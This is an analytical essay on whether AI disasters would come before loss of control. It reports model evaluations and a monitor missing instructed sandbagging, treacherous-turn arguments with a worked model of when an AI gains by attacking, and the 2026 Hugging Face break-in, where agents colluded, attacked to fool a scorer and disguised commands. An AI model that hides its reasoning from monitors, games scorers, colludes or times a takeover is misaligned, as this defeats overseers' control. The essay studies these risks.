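For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all four. On one, with a threshold of 0.60, it scored 0.528, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. On another, with a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43 and GPT-6 Astra only 0.45. The two models differed much more on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt that finished. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit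 that works on biological risks, GPT-6 Astra set a record on the group's main virology test but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on another test of biological knowledge.

Even a model that passed the Critical tests could not kill millions of people by itself. Someone would still have to make the pathogen, and it would have to spread faster than health services could respond. A known disease may already have a vaccine or a treatment, so the danger at the High level depends on how good a country's public health is. A new disease would face fewer defences, so the Critical level is closer to the minimum capability needed for mass-casualty harm. No model in these tests had reached the Critical level.

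### Evidence about loss of control

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of whether AI systems have the properties that could lead to a loss of control. They define loss of control as a situation where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This falls far short of permanent disempowerment, since developers who cannot steer a system may still be able to delete it.

Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote and then gave a verdict on each of eight properties.

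| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score without doing the intended task | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a different goal from the one developers intended | Weakly plausible |
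| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. A very likely danger could get the same rating if nobody had tested it well.

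The main weakness is that the results may not apply outside the laboratory. None of the 19 studies did well on this, because researchers usually put models in artificial situations, and a model that deceives people there may not do so in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues doubt that evidence about the most dangerous properties can ever get much better, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI could escape and spread would itself be dangerous. They also suspect that their selection favoured striking results, because studies that find nothing get less attention, yet even with this likely bias the verdict was no stronger.

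Autonomous replication is probably the most relevant property for permanent control, since an AI that could not keep copies of itself running would be easy to remove. Its verdict was one of the least supportive of the eight properties, with only two studies and conflicting findings.

The assessment covers systems only up to mid-2025 and leaves out gradual loss of control. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, but some later evidence is more worrying. A few months after the cut-off, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were more often telling tests apart from real use. Both findings could be true, because a model may recognise the style of a test without knowing much about itself. That alone would make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

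Companies often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that this can fail. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught it less than 11 per cent of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret.

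The researchers had *told* the model to do this, so the result shows that it can, not that it is inclined to. In another test, monitors that could also see the model's actions did better, catching every attack on a decoy computer. The model also failed to do long, complicated reasoning in secret. But the first result makes every low score in these evaluations less reassuring, including the biology scores, because a model could in principle have been holding back. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra had held back.

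Test results also differ on whether GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than earlier OpenAI models when nobody asks it to misbehave. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that many organisations rely on) without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could hold if the model behaves better in ordinary office work but worse in the rarer situations where hacking offers a shortcut. If so, AISI's result matters more for loss of control, because the harm would come from the rare cases.

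AI has also behaved in unauthorised ways outside simulations. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system, and within minutes staff began to review what the agent was doing. The incident is stronger evidence than an artificial test that current AI can act outside its instructions, but it doesn't show that AI could keep control against people who wanted it back.

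### Why success in a test is not yet feasibility

Whether an AI system can cause harm depends on its access and the defences it faces as well as its ability, and a test usually fixes the access and defences in advance. AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra access to a network, removed the safeguards that an ordinary user would face, and included nobody who would try to stop it. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but a power company will have different defences and may improve them once it reads the results.

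The safeguards may not make a difference for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In tests published in July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open model with similar skills would arrive between January and April 2027 if the gap stayed the same. The gap may change, because GPT-6 Astra was an unusually large advance. AISI had already cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

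Defenders can use the same abilities. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the autumn of 2026, and British officials credit AI with making such repairs faster. Each repair raises the skill an attacker needs. Organisations that install repairs slowly are most at risk, and hospitals and water companies often run old equipment that is hard to update. The capability an AI needs to harm infrastructure may therefore fall in some places while it rises in others.

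Tests can also make AI look less capable than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because a longer run, better tools or extra training might bring out abilities that its testers missed. AISI has found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power. It has also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate scores.

### What the results suggest about the order of the floors

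The results so far are roughly what we would expect if taking lasting control required the most capability. AI can carry out a difficult computer break-in without help, though nobody has shown that it can turn one into a long outage. It may be able to help a novice with a known biological threat, but it falls short on tests for creating new ones. It sometimes ignores instructions and can hide its reasoning when told to, but in the clearest real-world case, people noticed quickly.

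But the evidence for a large gap is weaker than it looks. Evidence that AI can keep control is lacking partly because testers measure the lower levels of harm much more thoroughly. AISI can count how often a model breaks into a network, but no comparable test measures whether an AI could govern a country, or even hold a single data centre for a month while its owners tried to retake it.

Even a large gap in capability could close quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, but the next major model succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

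Biology is a reason to doubt that all skills will improve this way. A model learning to hack can find out within seconds whether an attack worked, whereas a laboratory experiment may take days or weeks. AI may therefore become dangerous first in fields where it can practise quickly, whatever the size of the harm. Breaking into a computer system needs only software, but a lasting outage, an epidemic and permanent rule all depend on physical work that is slower to learn. If so, the largest gap might be between harm that AI can do entirely through computers and harm that requires control of the physical world, which includes both mass deaths and lasting control.

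Testing models on a cyber range with AI-assisted defenders would give a better idea of the gap between doing damage and keeping control. If models that break in almost every time usually lost access within hours of being discovered, that would suggest a wide gap. If they regularly kept access for weeks, the gap would look much narrower, at least on computers.

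## Whether smaller disasters would come first and serve as warnings

If an AI needs much less capability to kill millions of people than to rule for good, AI that can do the killing should exist first. Some people find this hopeful, because a disaster that humanity survives might frighten governments into acting before anything worse becomes possible. For that to happen, the ability to cause mass deaths has to arrive before the ability to take permanent control, a disaster has to occur between the two, and people have to respond well to it. If those had probabilities of 80, 30 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of a useful warning would be only

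0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 12%.

Test results from 2026 suggest that AI will be able to do damage before it can end human control, but they don't show how long before. The order would matter less if millions of copies of a human-level AI could take over, since the same copies might become able to kill millions at about the same time. It would matter least if people lost control gradually, because AI able to cause a disaster might exist throughout that process without causing one, and each year without a disaster would make it seem safer to hand over more decisions.

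### Why a capable AI might wait

An AI that can cause a disaster may have good reasons to wait. Suppose it wants something its developers would never allow. If it attacks while people can still switch it off, it will probably fail and lose any later chance, whereas behaving well will lead people to give it more computers and permissions. An AI that plans well would therefore cooperate until it was strong enough to win, then attack. Nick Bostrom called this sudden change of behaviour the *treacherous turn* in *Superintelligence*.

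This makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because an AI that is waiting behaves just like one that shares its developers' goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar problem, *deceptive alignment*, in which a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once people are using it. Early failures can also mislead developers. They may correct a clumsy model's misbehaviour, notice that cleverer models misbehave less, and conclude that the problem is going away, when the cleverer models may only have learned to avoid misbehaviour that people notice.

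If the most dangerous AIs wait to attack until they expect to win, they will cause no early disasters, and the years without an attack will not be evidence of safety.

But to carry out a treacherous turn, an AI would need goals that reach years into the future, a fairly accurate idea of its own strength, and the ability to fool everyone who studies it for as long as it waits. Bales and colleagues note that it isn't certain advanced AI will have goals of its own. An AI that had such goals but overestimated its chances would attack too soon and fail, which would warn people but might also kill many of them.

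### Why a weaker AI might act early

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may retrain it or replace it with a model that has different goals, or a rival AI may take over first. Sotala therefore thinks an AI might attack while its chance of winning is still slim. Some AIs might aim only for enough independence to resist a stronger AI, rather than for world domination.

A simple model shows when waiting pays. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it attacks today, and that this chance doubles every year for the next four years. Suppose also that in each year there is a probability *r* that someone retrains, replaces or defeats the AI before it acts. If it plans to attack after *n* years, its chance of success is

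5% × 2ⁿ × (1 − r)ⁿ.

Waiting is the better plan for the AI whenever *r* is below 50 per cent. If *r* is 20 per cent, its chance of success rises from 5 per cent now to about 33 per cent after four years. If *r* is 60 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent over the same period, so the AI should attack at once, even though the attack has a 95 per cent chance of failing.

So the treacherous turn predicts a long calm, while Sotala's argument predicts failed attacks, some of which might kill millions. Failed attacks are more likely if many developers are racing to build AI systems and those systems have different goals, because each system then has more rivals to fear. Faster progress could make failed attacks less likely. If the AI's chance of winning doubled every six months, waiting would be the better choice unless *r* was above 75 per cent. But its rivals would also improve faster,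 which would raise *r*.

### Misuse and accidents

Terrorists and accidents could cause early disasters even if every misaligned AI waited. A terrorist group that already has a capable enough model gains little by delaying, and an accident requires only that someone connects an unreliable system to something dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050. That is about 4 per cent a year if the risk is constant, though most such disasters might be far too small to count as mass-casualty harm.

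But misuse and accidents might draw people's attention to the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, governments might restrict the release of such models and make laboratories check their customers. These precautions would be sensible, but they would do little about a misaligned AI working inside the company that built it. Some people might even find the attack reassuring about misalignment, since the AI did what its user asked. If a model's mistake caused an accident at a chemical plant, the plant's owners might decide that they needed a more capable model.

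### How long people would have

A wide gap in ability can be a short gap in time. Suppose the capability floors for mass deaths and permanent control are 40 points apart on some scale, and the best AI gains 10 points a year. The interval between them is

40 ÷ 10 = 4 years.

If AI gains 20 points a year instead, the interval is two years. With a 4 per cent chance of disaster each year, the chance of one happening in the interval falls from about 15 per cent to about 8 per cent.

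The chance of a useful warning falls much further, because faster AI progress doesn't speed up lawmaking. If new rules take 18 months to come into force, a disaster is early enough only if it happens in the first two and a half years of a four-year interval, or in the first six months of a two-year one. Doubling the pace of progress cuts the chance of a disaster that early from about 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

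The best evidence about the actual pace comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. The table applies these figures to the invented four-year interval.

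| Pace of progress | Interval | Chance of a disaster in the interval | Chance of one at least 18 months before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 years | 15% | 10% |
| 1.1 times as fast | 3.6 years | 14% | 8% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.9 years | 11% | 5% |
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 8% | 2% |
| 2.9 times as fast | 1.4 years | 5% | 0% |

The real yearly risk would probably rise as AI became more capable and more widely used, so the chances might not fall this steeply.

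METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. If the acceleration continued, AI would cross the second half of the gap faster than the first. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The lower figure for all companies is also hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

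Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole at Google DeepMind, though AI has automated some parts of the work. But according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

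Both assessments could be right, since companies may be automating their research at different speeds. METR had the advantage of being an outsider, while Google was assessing itself. I would not infer from either assessment that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but faster research at a single company could shorten the interval if its AI were the first able to take control.

Both also measure AI research better than they measure the other things lasting control might require. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at tasks with clear answers while robots and chip factories improved at the old rate. In that case, AI might reach the minimum capability for a cyber disaster early but still take many years to reach the minimum for permanent control.

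People may not know how fast the interval is passing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

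Companies set capability thresholds in advance so that they don't have to rely on disasters for warnings, but they may not recognise when a model crosses one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If people took six months to agree that a model had crossed such a threshold, the delay would use up a quarter of a two-year interval.

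### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest warning so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

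The agents discovered one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

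OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for secret information, such as solutions, that would help them cheat. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their attempts to tamper with the records of their actions had some success. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some commands as others, though only on a small scale.

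Hugging Face's security team detected the attack and stopped it on the company's own systems. Unlike an AI preparing a treacherous turn, the agents sought a passing score within days and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. This is some evidence that misaligned AI will misbehave openly before it can take control.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was less hopeful. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she points out that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and thinks they could easily have been much more secretive if they had been trying to fool people. She expects the best agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company within six months. Such a group might recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later AI. Cotra therefore fears the attack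 was the last clear warning people will get.

That is one person's judgement, and each step after the first is more speculative. OpenAI has also tightened its security since. But in the break-in, agents cooperated on a large scale and tried to hide what they had done, both of which would help an AI waiting to take over.

METR's findings have limits too. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and they had so many long transcripts to review that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

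### What OpenAI, courts and legislators did

OpenAI responded within weeks by pausing some work with frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, then introducing stricter isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August the company announced that it was slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds.

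OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the slowdown by citing both the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. So it's hard to tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to the break-in alone. The slowdown was also short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Later that month, OpenAI had to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models again because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described training without any live internet access and a system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The first response was quick but did not prevent a related failure two months later, which led to stronger controls. Developers may be able to learn from small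 failures in this way, but nobody could rely on that approach if a single failure might be permanent.

Isolation and monitoring also do not explain why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigators to trace such incidents to their causes. They would check, for example, whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave. If developers only penalise the misbehaviour they catch, the agents may get better at avoiding detection, which would make the next warning harder to see.

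In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal. The company later proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits and show that their safeguards work before going beyond them. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes, the proposal doesn't say exactly where the first limit should be. OpenAI also says that its own pause set it back against competitors. A company that falls behind because it heeded one warning may be slower to heed the next, unless its rivals have to stop too.

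Courts and legislators have moved more slowly. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. The lawsuit could make companies more careful if it succeeds, but its claims are so far unproven. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and its supporters had many other reasons to want it.

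There is some evidence that warnings lead to action. One company accepted delays and let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure, even though nobody had been hurt. But it chose most of these measures itself and could reverse them. If AI becomes able to end human control only two years after it becomes able to cause mass deaths, there may be time for little more than voluntary changes like these.

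Deaths would create far more pressure, though people often respond most to disasters that happen close to home. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003. Taiwan, which had a serious outbreak, prepared for another epidemic and reacted quickly to Covid-19 in 2020. Many countries that had few or no SARS cases were much less ready, even though their governments knew what had happened.

A lethal disaster could also be harder to respond to than the break-in. OpenAI owned the machines, had records of what the agents did and could stop the agents. After an AI-assisted epidemic, investigators might need months to discover that anyone had used AI, and the epidemic might have damaged the institutions that had to respond. If the attackers had used an open-weight model, no company could switch off the copies other people had already downloaded.
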